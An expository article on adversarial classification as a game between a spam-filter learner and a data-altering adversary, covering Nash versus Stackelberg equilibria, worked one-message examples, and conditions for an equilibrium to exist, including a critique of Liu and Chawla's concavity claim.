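# Nash equilibrium between a classifier and an adversary who alters its data: existence and computation

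## The game between a classifier and an adversary who alters its data

A classifier is a rule that sorts objects into classes, and a computer usually learns the rule from examples that people have already sorted. Standard methods assume that the objects it sorts later come from the same distribution as those examples. The assumption fails when somebody profits from the classifier's mistakes. If an email provider trains a spam filter on last month's mail, spammers whose messages it blocks respell the telltale words, add innocent ones and try again. Credit card fraud and network intrusion follow much the same pattern.

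Researchers in adversarial classification model the problem as a game between two players. The learner chooses the classifier's weights, and the adversary chooses a transformation of the data that the classifier will see in use. Each player tries to minimize an objective that depends on both choices. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can lower its own objective by changing only its own choice. The adversary does not alter the training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a review of the field, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) call this kind of attack evasion and reserve "poisoning" for attacks on the training data.

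*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) illustrates an equilibrium with a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day, because infected machines send spam in bulk. The malware's author cuts the daily volume to stay under the threshold, but not to nearly zero, because a machine that sends no spam brings in no money. The operator could lower the threshold again, but the detector would then flag too many uninfected machines. At some combination of volume and threshold, both sides stop adjusting. If a lot of spam still gets through at that point, the operator can change the game, for example by also monitoring the system calls that programs make.

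### Classifiers, losses and regularizers

A spam filter first turns each message into a vector x, a list of numbers called features. The simplest scheme has one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The label y is +1 for spam, the positive class, and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a vector w. It computes the score z = w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, and labels the message spam if the score is positive. If "lottery" has weight 0.8 and "meeting" has weight −0.5, a message with just these two words scores 0.3 and the filter blocks it. Without "lottery", the message scores −0.5 and passes.

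A loss function puts a number on how badly a score fits a label. The obvious candidate is the zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but its sudden jump makes it hard to minimize. Most of the work on these games uses smoother substitutes:

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − yz), the loss of the support vector machine
- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−yz)), the loss of logistic regression
- squared loss: (y − z)²

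For a spam message they come out as follows.

| Score z | Zero-one | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |

The squared loss penalizes any distance from the label, so a score of 2 adds to the loss even though the filter has classified the message correctly.

All three substitutes are convex in the score. A function f is convex if f(tu + (1−t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1−t) f(v) for any two points u and v and any t between 0 and 1. In one dimension, this means the graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. A function is concave if its negative is convex. Convexity is useful for minimization because every local minimum of a convex function is global. Likewise, concavity is useful for maximization because it makes every local maximum global.

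A regularizer is a penalty that a player adds to its cost function. The learner's regularizer penalizes large weights, usually through the squared length w·w, which discourages fitting the training messages too closely. The adversary's regularizer penalizes large changes to the data, because they can make a message useless to the adversary. For example, an advertisement rewritten to read like a conference announcement will get past the spam filter but won't sell the product.

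### Best responses and equilibrium

Write θ_L(w, D) for the learner's cost and θ_A(w, D) for the adversary's, where D stands for the transformation. A best response is a choice that gives a player the lowest cost when the other player's choice is held fixed. A pair (w\*, D\*) is a Nash equilibrium when each half is a best response to the other:

θ_L(w\*, D\*) ≤ θ_L(w, D\*) for every w the learner could choose,

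θ_A(w\*, D\*) ≤ θ_A(w\*, D) for every D the adversary could choose.

The inequalities cover only changes by one player at a time. They don't show whether both players would be better off if they changed together, or whether the learner's cost at the equilibrium is low enough for the classifier to be useful.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The learner can then use the minimax strategy, which chooses the w that minimizes the largest loss the adversary could inflict. Most earlier work on robust classifiers took this approach. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer objected that a spam filter may be minimizing its error rate while the spammer is maximizing revenue. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, so the minimax strategy is too pessimistic against a spammer who only wants money. They also warned that the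 equilibrium strategy can give the learner a higher loss than the minimax strategy if the adversary will accept higher losses of its own to do damage.

The definition above suits players who move simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) sees that choice and plays a best response to it.

In either case the theory assumes that each player knows the other's cost function. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this doubtful in security, where adversaries try to hide their goals and capabilities. The objection is fair, though some of the costs can be estimated. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest measuring them by the traffic that a network of infected machines gives up to avoid detection, or by the money a loan applicant spends on improving a profile. They also propose rerunning the model under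 different penalties, which seems a minimum precaution when nobody has observed the penalties directly.

### One shift for many messages

Liu and Chawla's model of 2010 is the simpler of the two cost models that recur below. The adversary chooses a single vector α and adds it to the data, and both players look at the same quantity:

J(w, α) = −λ′ α·α + λ w·w + C′ Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + α)).

The learner chooses w to make J small and the adversary chooses α to make J large. The sum is the classifier's loss on the shifted data, and the constant C′ sets its weight. The term λ w·w is the learner's regularizer. The term −λ′ α·α is the adversary's, with a minus sign because the adversary is maximizing. Since the adversary's cost is simply −J, the game is zero-sum, and the two equilibrium inequalities merge into one line:

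J(w\*, α) ≤ J(w\*, α\*) ≤ J(w, α\*) for every w and α.

Such a point is a saddle point.

The spammer's objective contains the learner's penalty on weights, but this does not affect the spammer's choice. The players move simultaneously, so the spammer cannot influence w, and the penalty is the same for every α. Brückner and Scheffer use the same fact in a game where the players have opposite losses but separate regularizers, which makes it non-zero-sum. They prove that if this game has a unique Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is the minimax solution of a single joint cost, which, like J, is the loss plus the learner's regularizer minus the adversary's.

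There is a discrepancy to watch for. Liu and Chawla's formula adds α to every message, legitimate ones included, while their text and experiments shift only the positive class. The two versions are different games. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss, and equally many spam and legitimate messages have scores that incur some loss. A small shift of everything towards the legitimate side raises the loss on each of those spam messages and lowers it by the same amount on each of the legitimate ones. The total stays where it was, and the adversary has paid the penalty for nothing. A learner whose score includes a free constant b could go further and cancel any common shift completely, by subtracting w·α from b. The version that agrees with the text is

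J(w, α) = −λ′ α·α + λ w·w + C′ [ Σ_spam loss(+1, w·(xᵢ + α)) + Σ_legitimate loss(−1, w·xᵢ) ].

In this game the adversary can gain by altering its messages. If all m spam messages already incur some hinge loss, its best response is α = −(C′m / 2λ′) w. This shifts the messages in the direction opposite to w, and the shift is larger when the weights are large or the penalty λ′ on changes is small.

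In both versions, the loss is convex in α as well as in w, which suits the classifier's minimization but makes the adversary's maximization difficult. Only the penalty −λ′ α·α adds concavity to the adversary's objective, and whether it adds enough to make the objective concave depends on the loss and on how λ′ compares with the size of the weights.

### A separate change for each message

Brückner and Scheffer's adversary can rewrite every message differently, and each player has a cost of its own. The fullest statement is in Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. With ẋᵢ for the changed version of message xᵢ, and n messages in all, the costs are

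θ_L = Σᵢ c_L,i ℓ_L(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_L / 2) w·w,

θ_A = Σᵢ c_A,i ℓ_A(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_A / 2n) Σᵢ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The subscripts L and A replace the −1 and +1 of the original; the 2009 paper swaps those two signs. Each player has its own loss ℓ and its own regularization parameter ρ, which sets the strength of its penalty. The adversary's penalty is the average squared distance between the old messages and the new. The cost factors c are positive, sum to one for each player, and reflect how much each message matters to that player. For instance, losing a legitimate business letter may be a disaster for the provider, while a missed spam message takes up a little storage.

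Each player's true expected cost depends on future mail, so neither can compute it. Both use the altered training messages as a substitute for that mail. Brückner and colleagues explain that because these messages are not test data, the learner still needs a regularizer after taking the adversary into account.

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) considers three losses for the adversary. The worst-case loss is the negative of the learner's loss. The linear loss is the score z, so the adversary always gains by lowering the score further. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^z), also rises with the score, but it levels off near zero once the score is low enough for a message to pass the classifier easily. Brückner and colleagues use the name Nash logistic regression for the simultaneous game in which the learner uses the ordinary logistic loss and the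 adversary uses this mirrored version.

Neither the linear loss nor log(1 + e^z) depends on the label, because the adversary in the 2011 and 2012 papers stands for all senders, including honest ones, who also suffer when the filter blocks their messages. Honest mail mostly scores low already, so its senders have little reason in the model to change it. At the weakest penalty that Brückner and Scheffer tried, the modelled sender added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. In the spam experiments of the 2009 paper, Brückner and Scheffer instead fix the change to legitimate mail at zero and let each feature of a spam message change by at most half its original value.

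A game with one message and one feature is small enough to solve by hand. Let the message be spam with x = 2. Give the learner the squared loss with ρ_L = 1.5, and the adversary the linear loss with ρ_A = 1. The cost factors are both 1, and

θ_L = (1 − wẋ)² + 0.75 w²,

θ_A = wẋ + ½(ẋ − 2)².

Setting the derivative of θ_A with respect to ẋ to zero gives the adversary's best response, ẋ = 2 − w. The same step for the learner gives w = ẋ / (ẋ² + 0.75). Both equations hold only at w = 0.5 and ẋ = 1.5, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. The learner's cost there is 0.25 and the adversary's is 0.875. If the learner alone moves to w = 1, its cost rises to 1. If the adversary alone returns to the original message or cuts the feature further, to ẋ = 1, its cost also rises to 1. A learner trained on the unaltered message would choose a weight of about 0.42, so in this example the adversary's presence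 makes the learner give more weight to the feature under attack.

The same cost functions cover classifiers that are not linear in the raw features. One replaces x with a richer description of the message, φ(x), and keeps the classifier linear in φ(x). A kernel is a function k(x, x′) equal to φ(x)·φ(x′), which lets a program use φ without computing φ(x) itself. Brückner and colleagues assume that w and the descriptions of all the changed messages are weighted sums of the descriptions of the n training messages. The learner then chooses n weights, and the adversary chooses an n × n matrix of weights, where the identity matrix means no change. A real spammer would still have to find a message with the chosen description. There may be many such messages, but each player's cost is the same for all of them.

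### Where the models came from

This line of research starts with *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues. Their adversary alters only malicious messages, incurs a cost for each feature it changes, and alters a message only if the benefit of fooling the filter exceeds the total cost. They state, without printing the proof, that a Nash equilibrium always exists when each possible change has a cost of either one unit or infinity. They left the general case open because the number of available strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, and worked out one move and one countermove for a simple probabilistic filter. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a short forerunner of their 2010 article, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked whether the contest between filter and spammer has to go on forever, and modelled it as a Stackelberg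 game with the adversary as leader. Liu and Chawla also made the adversary the leader in a 2009 workshop paper, and their 2010 article introduced convex losses and the shared objective J. In Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 paper, the players move simultaneously and each has its own cost function. Their 2011 paper keeps the separate cost functions but makes the learner the leader, on the grounds that a spammer can probe a filter before writing messages to evade it. Their 2012 paper, written with Kanzow, returns to simultaneous moves. Kanzow had found a flaw in the 2009 proof that the equilibrium is unique.

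## Deciding who moves first, and what equilibrium then means

Liu and Chawla's 2010 article sets up a Stackelberg game between adversary and learner and then solves for a Nash equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, the follower reacts to the leader, while the definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the other player's choice fixed. The two can be reconciled by specifying exactly what the follower chooses.

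### The follower's strategy is a rule

Suppose the learner leads. It publishes w, and the adversary sees w before altering the data. The learner's strategy is still a vector of weights, but the adversary's is now a rule r, which gives a reply r(w) to every w that the learner might publish. A Nash equilibrium of this sequential game is a pair (w\*, r\*) such that r\*(w\*) is a best response to w\* and

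θ_L(w\*, r\*(w\*)) ≤ θ_L(w, r\*(w)) for every w the learner could choose.

When the learner moves first, the adversary's rule for responding to the weights w is fixed, but the data change with w. In the simultaneous game, the learner compares weights on fixed data.

A Stackelberg equilibrium meets both conditions, so it is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. It also requires the rule to give a best response to every w, including those the learner never publishes, which game theorists call subgame perfection. As Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues explain, this requirement removes the Nash equilibria that depend on threats the follower would not carry out.

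The pair of actual choices, w\* and r\*(w\*), need not be a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, suspects that most game theorists would regard a leader's commitment to a single action as creating a different game, with its own timing and information. When reading the literature on adversarial learning, it is therefore useful to check whether two equilibria belong to the same game before comparing them.

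### When the order makes no difference

In Liu and Chawla's zero-sum game, the outcome is min_w max_α J if the learner leads and max_α min_w J if the adversary leads. For any w and α,

min_w′ J(w′, α) ≤ J(w, α) ≤ max_α′ J(w, α′).

The left side doesn't involve w and the right side doesn't involve α, so the largest possible left side is still no bigger than the smallest possible right side:

max_α min_w J ≤ min_w max_α J.

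In other words, the learner never loses by moving second, and neither does the adversary.

Suppose J has a saddle point (w\*, α\*). If the learner chooses w\*, J cannot exceed J(w\*, α\*), so the min-max value is at most J(w\*, α\*). If the adversary chooses α\*, J cannot fall below J(w\*, α\*), so the max-min value is at least J(w\*, α\*). Since the max-min value is never greater than the min-max value, all three are equal.

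A one-message game shows the agreement. The message is spam with a single feature, originally 1, which the adversary changes to x. Let

J = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w² − ½(x − 1)².

The learner's best response is w = x/(1 + x²), and the adversary's best response to a weight w between 0 and 1 is x = 1/(1 + w). The players end up at w ≈ 0.466 and x ≈ 0.682, with J ≈ 0.291, whether one of them moves first or they move simultaneously.

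The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states that Stackelberg equilibria and saddle points are the same pairs when min-max equals max-min. This holds if the follower has only one best response, but it can fail when several tie. If the learner's penalty in the example is reduced to 0.05w², a learner who leads will choose w = 1. The two squared terms then cancel and J is 0.05 for every x, so the adversary has no preference. Any x completes a Stackelberg equilibrium, but only x ≈ 0.113 and x ≈ 0.887 complete a saddle point, because at any other x the learner would want a different weight.

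The two values can also differ. Suppose a filter can watch for only one of two words, and a spammer has to use one of them. The learner's cost is −1 if it picks the spammer's word and 1 if it doesn't. Whoever moves second wins, so max-min is −1 and min-max is 1. This game is matching pennies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) checks all four combinations of choices and finds that in each, one player would rather switch, so only a randomized equilibrium exists.

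What Liu and Chawla's phrase can mean therefore depends on whether J has a saddle point. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, describe the 2010 model as a max-min problem in which the adversary moves first. If J has a saddle point, this problem has the same value as the simultaneous game, and, apart from ties, its solution is also a Nash equilibrium of that game. If J has no saddle point, the max-min problem may still have a solution, but that solution is a Nash equilibrium only of the sequential game.

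### One message, three outcomes

With separate cost functions, the order of moves usually matters even if an equilibrium exists. Keep the same message and the same learner, but give the adversary the linear loss, so that it simply wants a low score:

θ_L = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w²,

θ_A = wx + ½(x − 1)².

Setting each derivative to zero gives the best responses, w = x/(1 + x²) for the learner and x = 1 − w for the adversary.

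If the players move simultaneously, both equations must hold. Substituting the first into the second gives x³ − x² + 2x − 1 = 0. The left side always increases with x, so the only solution is x ≈ 0.570, which gives w ≈ 0.430.

If the learner leads, it replaces x by the adversary's reply 1 − w and minimizes

½(1 − w + w²)² + ½w².

The derivative is 2w³ − 3w² + 4w − 1, which is zero at w ≈ 0.306. The adversary replies with x ≈ 0.694.

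If the adversary leads, it replaces w by the learner's reply and minimizes

x²/(1 + x²) + ½(x − 1)².

The minimum is where 2x/(1 + x²)² = 1 − x, at x ≈ 0.403. The learner replies with w ≈ 0.347.

| Order of moves | w | x | Learner's cost | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.377 | 0.338 |
| Learner leads | 0.306 | 0.694 | 0.357 | 0.259 |
| Adversary leads | 0.347 | 0.403 | 0.430 | 0.318 |

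The score wx is positive in every row, so the filter blocks the message each time. The costs differ because the squared loss measures how far the score is from 1.

Each player does better by leading than by moving simultaneously. The learner gains about 0.020 by using a smaller weight, which gives the adversary less reason to cut the feature. The adversary also gains about 0.020, by cutting the feature enough to make the learner rely on it less. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain that a leader can always commit to its part of a Nash equilibrium, so it can do no worse than in that equilibrium. They assume that a follower with several best responses picks the one that is best for the leader. The example doesn't need this assumption, because each player always has only one best response.

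Neither outcome in which one player leads is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. When the learner leads and x is at 0.694, the learner could cut its cost to 0.337 by raising its weight from 0.306 to 0.468. But if the adversary sees the new weight and reacts, the learner's cost becomes 0.392, which is higher than before the change. The learner must therefore be unable, or at least known to be unwilling, to revise the weight afterwards. The adversary has the same problem when it leads, because once the learner has settled on a weight of 0.347, the adversary would rather restore the feature to 0.653.

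The example also shows why subgame perfection is needed. Suppose the adversary announces that it will use x = 0.570 whatever weight the learner publishes. If the learner believes this, its best weight is 0.430, and x = 0.570 is a best response to that weight. The simultaneous outcome is therefore also a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the learner leads. But the announcement is not credible, because if the learner published 0.306 instead, the adversary's loss would be 0.267 at x = 0.570 and 0.259 at its best response.

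### Leading or following

The guarantee for leaders compares leading with simultaneous play, not with following. In the table, both players do best when the learner leads, and the adversary, as follower, gains the most.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, found the opposite preference in a similar setting, where a logistic regression classifier faces manipulators who can shift their features by a limited distance. They prove that neither side is worse off if the manipulators move first. In their simulations, both sides strictly prefer this order when the allowed shift is 2 and either 10% or 50% of the data are in the honest class. The two orders give the same result when the allowed shift is 1, or when 90% of the data are honest.

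The two results disagree largely because of a detail in the adversary's cost. Zrnic and colleagues measure the manipulators' gain as the shift times the weight, leaving out the score of the unaltered data. Doing the same in the example means subtracting w from the adversary's cost, which becomes w(x − 1) + ½(x − 1)². The best x for any given w stays the same, so the first two pairs in the table don't change. But an adversary who leads now benefits from a large weight, because its gain is the amount it cuts times the weight. It therefore limits its cut, choosing x ≈ 0.646, and the learner replies with w ≈ 0.456. The learner's cost is then 0.353, slightly below the 0.357 it gets by leading, and the adversary also does better than in either of the other two orders.

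So a term that is irrelevant in the simultaneous game can change which player should lead. Modeling the adversary as leader requires knowing how its cost depends on the classifier itself as well as on the altered data, which is difficult in practice.

### When to play the Nash strategy

Brückner and colleagues argue that it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium only when four conditions hold:

- both players move simultaneously
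- both know the two cost functions and the choices open to each side
- both try to make their own cost as low as possible
- the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium

The last condition is there because the players cannot coordinate. If there are two equilibria, the learner may choose its strategy from one while the adversary chooses its strategy from the other, and the resulting combination can be arbitrarily bad for either of them. This problem does not arise in finite zero-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that players in these games can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, with the same payoffs.

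The third condition is more demanding than it sounds. According to Brückner and Scheffer, both players may do arbitrarily badly if the learner plays its equilibrium strategy and the adversary does not. The guarantee fails if a spammer follows habit or copies last year's campaign.

How much the adversary has to know depends on the order of moves. An adversary who cannot see w has to work it out from the learner's cost function, whereas a follower can observe it. Korzhyk and colleagues find the first requirement much harder to justify, and suggest that this may be why the security systems in use at airports rely on Stackelberg models. The learner needs to know the adversary's costs in both cases, at least in a game played once. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) drop this requirement by having the learner publish one classifier after another.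 The learner sees only the altered features and the true labels, and its performance gradually approaches that of the best fixed classifier, allowing for how the manipulators would have responded to that classifier.

### The dispute over who leads

Brückner and Scheffer object to models in which the adversary leads. The adversary in such a model reveals how the data will change before the learner chooses a classifier, which a spammer, for example, doesn't do. The learner then faces an ordinary training problem on the altered data, which defeats the purpose of adversarial learning.

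Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues instead start the game after the learner has chosen which attributes to monitor and has a first classifier running. The adversary changes its data to get past that classifier, and the learner observes the change and retunes the parameters. They want to predict how well a set of attributes will hold up in the long run, so that an organization can decide whether to invest in it. For that purpose it makes sense to let the learner move last, since it does retrain in practice.

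The weak point of this argument is that the adversary can move again too. In the example, the spammer would want to rewrite its messages after the filter is retuned, and nothing stops it. The best answer in the literature comes from Zrnic and colleagues, who let the relative speed of adaptation determine who leads. If a filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to find the best response to it, and the learner is in effect the leader. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, each campaign spends nearly all its time facing a filter that has already adapted to it. A sensible spammer then plans for the retrained filter, which makes the spammer the leader.

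On this view, both camps are right about some systems. The modeller should treat the player who revises more slowly as the leader. If neither side is clearly slower, the simultaneous game is the more natural choice. Brückner and colleagues recommend playing it repeatedly when the learner can add each observed attack to its training data and update the model.

### When the adversary can probe the classifier

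Probing violates the first of the four conditions. Zhou and colleagues describe how spammers can send a few carefully designed messages through a filter and make an educated guess about where its decision boundary lies. Keeping the filter secret offers limited protection. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) note in *Strategic Classification* that details may leak and that outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. Brückner and colleagues, however, consider it pessimistic to assume that the adversary knows everything, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences.

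A learner may therefore not know whether it is leading. In the example, the Nash weight of 0.430 is the safe option. An adversary who discovers it has no reason to change its reply, so the learner's cost is 0.377 with or without probing. Against an adversary who can see the weight, however, the learner could have reduced its cost to 0.357 by publishing 0.306. But if the adversary can't see the weight and sticks to its own Nash choice of 0.570, a weight of 0.306 raises the learner's cost to 0.388. Of these two weights, 0.306 gives the lower average cost if the chance that the adversary sees the weight is above about one third.

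Korzhyk and colleagues identify a class of security games in which this dilemma doesn't arise, because the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy. In their games the defender assigns guards to targets, and the example shows that the result does not hold for classifiers in general.

An adversary may also have partial or outdated information about the classifier, which can be worse for the learner than full disclosure. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study people who try to learn a hidden classifier and then game their estimate of it. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding the classifier, and give a condition for it to be positive. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider applicants who respond to a weighted average of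 past classifiers, as when universities publish last year's cutoff scores. In the worst case, hiding the current classifier multiplies the learner's mistakes. Depending on the setting, the factor grows with how long applicants remember old classifiers, or with the number of profiles that applicants can alter to look the same.

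## Checking that an equilibrium exists

The examples so far have been small enough to solve by hand, but problems with thousands of weights and messages require an algorithm. If the algorithm never converges, it may be badly tuned, or there may be no equilibrium. A short test on the cost functions and the sets of choices can often show beforehand that an equilibrium exists.

### The test

The game between the learner and the adversary has at least one Nash equilibrium if

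- each player's set of choices is non-empty, compact and convex
- both costs are continuous in w and D together
- each player's cost is convex in that player's own choice, whatever the other player does

A set of vectors is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary. It is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The third condition does not restrict how a player's cost depends on the other player's choice. For instance, (1 − wx)² is convex in w for every fixed x, so it meets the condition for the learner, even though it is not convex in w and x together.

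The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It assigns to each pair (w, D) the set of all pairs (w′, D′) in which w′ is a best response to D and D′ is a best response to w. A pair that belongs to its own set is, by definition, a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if every set is non-empty and convex and the assignment has a closed graph, which is a continuity property.

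The collections are non-empty because a continuous cost on a compact set has a minimum. They are convex because if two choices both minimize a convex cost, so does every choice between them. For the closed graph, suppose that w₁, w₂, … are best responses to D₁, D₂, …, and that the two sequences converge to w and D. For every k and every alternative v,

θ_L(w_k, D_k) ≤ θ_L(v, D_k).

Since the cost is continuous, the inequality still holds in the limit, so w is a best response to D. The same argument works for the adversary.

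Nash (1950) used this proof in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, for players who randomize over a finite list of actions. He also noted that for two-person zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to what was then called the "main theorem", that max-min equals min-max. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved existence for games in which each player's constraints, as well as payoffs, may depend on the other players' choices. Rosen's games are "concave" because the players maximize payoffs instead of minimizing costs.

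The proof gives no method for finding the equilibrium. It also doesn't show that there is only one, which takes further conditions.

### Applying the test to separate cost functions

Brückner and colleagues apply the theorem to the game in which the adversary changes each message separately. Their Lemma 1 states that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium under three assumptions:

- both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score
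- both regularizers are twice continuously differentiable and uniformly strongly convex, meaning that their curvature stays above some positive number
- both sets of choices are non-empty, compact and convex, in finite dimensions

The score w·ẋ is linear in w when the messages are fixed, and linear in each ẋ when the weights are fixed. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and adding a convex regularizer keeps it convex. Each player's cost is therefore convex in that player's own variables.

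The lemma assumes more than existence requires. The second derivatives and strong convexity are needed only for the later proof of uniqueness. These assumptions exclude the hinge loss, so Brückner and colleagues suggest a smoothed version. An equilibrium still exists in this game with the ordinary hinge loss, because a player can minimize a convex cost even if it has a kink.

The linear and logistic adversary losses in the 2011 Stackelberg paper satisfy the lemma. The paper's third adversary loss, the worst-case loss, generally doesn't, because it is concave and the lemma requires a convex function.

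The model doesn't limit the weights, but the regularizers usually let us restrict them to a compact set. At w = 0, every score is zero, and the learner's loss is 1 with the hinge or squared loss and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with the logistic loss. These losses are never negative, so a weight vector whose penalty alone exceeds that amount can't be a best response. This gives ‖w‖ ≤ √(2/ρ_L) for the hinge and squared losses and ‖w‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2/ρ_L) for the logistic loss.

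Once the weights are bounded, so are the adversary's best responses. For example, an adversary with the linear loss moves message i by a distance of n c_A,i ‖w‖/ρ_A. One can therefore restrict both players to balls large enough to contain all these best responses and apply the test there. The equilibrium it guarantees is also an equilibrium of the original game, because neither player can do better outside its ball.

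### Half a word

Convexity of the choice sets is harder to arrange when features are binary. Suppose a spam message has one feature x, equal to 1 if a telltale word is present and 0 if the spammer deletes it. Let the costs be

θ_L = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w²,

θ_A = wx + 0.4(x − 1)².

The spammer's loss is w, the learner's weight on the word, if he keeps the word and 0.4 if he deletes it. If the word is present, the learner's best weight is 0.5, so the spammer deletes it. If the word is absent, the learner's best weight is 0, so the spammer puts it back. Each player's loss is continuous and convex in that player's own choice, but there is no equilibrium because the spammer's set of choices, {0, 1}, doesn't contain the points between 0 and 1.

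The usual remedy is to let x take any value from 0 to 1. The best responses are then x = 1 − 1.25w and w = x/(1 + x²), so the relaxed game has an equilibrium at w = 0.4 and x = 0.5. However, no real message has x = 0.5, because a message either contains the word or does not. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that binary features may be a restriction, and expect that relaxing the adversary's choices will typically make the learner more defensive than is optimal, but less defensive than a worst-case strategy.

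With kernels, the set of descriptions φ(x) has to be convex, which it may not be even if the set of messages is. If φ(x) = (x, x²), for example, the descriptions lie on a parabola, and the point halfway between two of them doesn't describe any message. Allowing weighted sums of descriptions makes the set convex, but the adversary in the model can then choose descriptions that no real message has.

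### A game without a regularizer

The second way to fail the test is to leave out the learner's regularizer. Take one spam message whose feature is originally 1, and let the costs be

θ_L = (wx − 1)²,

θ_A = (wx)² + (x − 1)².

The learner wants a score of 1, while the adversary wants a score of 0 but also wants to keep the feature near its original value. Both players' loss functions are continuous, and each is convex in that player's own choice.

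The adversary's best response is x = 1/(1 + w²), which is always positive. The learner's best response to a positive x is w = 1/x, which makes the score exactly 1. An equilibrium would have to satisfy both equations, so that

w = 1 + w².

This equation has no real solution. Whatever the weight is, the adversary shrinks the feature so much that the learner wants a larger one.

Capping the weight makes the choice set compact, and an equilibrium then exists. Because 1 + w² is always greater than w, the learner gains by increasing its weight whenever it is below the cap, so the equilibrium is at the cap.

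| Cap on w | Feature x | Score wx | Learner's cost | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.192 | 0.652 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.812 | 0.990 |

The theorem is correct about every row of the table, but the equilibrium is an artefact of the cap. Someone who picks 10 as a harmless technical limit will get a completely different and worse classifier than someone who picks 2. It's therefore worth checking whether a computed equilibrium lies on a bound that has no practical meaning and, if it does, loosening the bound and solving again.

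Adding the regularizer 0.1w² to the learner's cost fixes the problem properly. The learner's best response becomes w = x/(x² + 0.1), and the only equilibrium is at w ≈ 1.574 and x ≈ 0.288. Capping the weight at any value above 1.574 doesn't move this equilibrium.

### Why zero-sum games are harder

In a zero-sum game, the adversary minimizes −J, so the test requires J to be concave in the adversary's choice. But the loss term in J is convex in the shift α, so the adversary maximizes a convex function minus any penalty for changing the data.

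A convex objective may have two or more separate maxima, with lower values between them. The adversary's best responses then don't form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply. The penalty on changes prevents this if its curvature outweighs that of the loss, making the objective concave.

Liu and Chawla (2010), in *Mining adversarial patterns via regularized loss minimization*, claim that their objective is concave in α.

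With the hinge loss, the claim is false for every nonzero w. As α moves steadily in the direction opposite to w, a spam message with a score above 1 incurs no loss at first, and then its loss rises at a constant rate once the score drops below 1. The slope of J jumps up at that point, but the slope of a concave function can never increase. A larger λ′ doesn't help, because the quadratic penalty is smooth and can't cancel the jump.

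The logistic loss has no kinks, and its second derivative with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This is never more than ¼. A step of length one in the direction of w changes every score by ‖w‖, so the loss of each message contributes at most ‖w‖²/4 to the curvature. With n messages, the curvature of J in α is at most

−2λ′ + C′n‖w‖²/4.

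Liu and Chawla set λ = λ′ = ½ and C′ = 1/n, so the bound becomes −1 + ‖w‖²/4. This bound is negative when ‖w‖ is below 2, but for larger weights the objective need not be concave. For example, when ‖w‖ = 4, the curvature is 3 wherever all the scores are zero.

The learner's best response never has such large weights. At w = 0, the logistic loss plus the learner's penalty is ln 2, so a best response must satisfy ½‖w‖² ≤ ln 2. Its norm ‖w‖ is therefore at most √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, and for these weights the curvature in α is at most −0.65. The adversary's best shift is also bounded, because under these constants it is never longer than ‖w‖. The game therefore passes the test when the weights are restricted to ‖w‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2), and it has a saddle point, which is unique because J is strictly convex in w and strictly concave in α.

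So with the logistic loss, Liu and Chawla's claim is false as a statement about all weights and true for the weights that matter. For other constants, the same reasoning guarantees a saddle point if

λλ′ > (C′n)² (ln 2)/8 ≈ 0.087 (C′n)².

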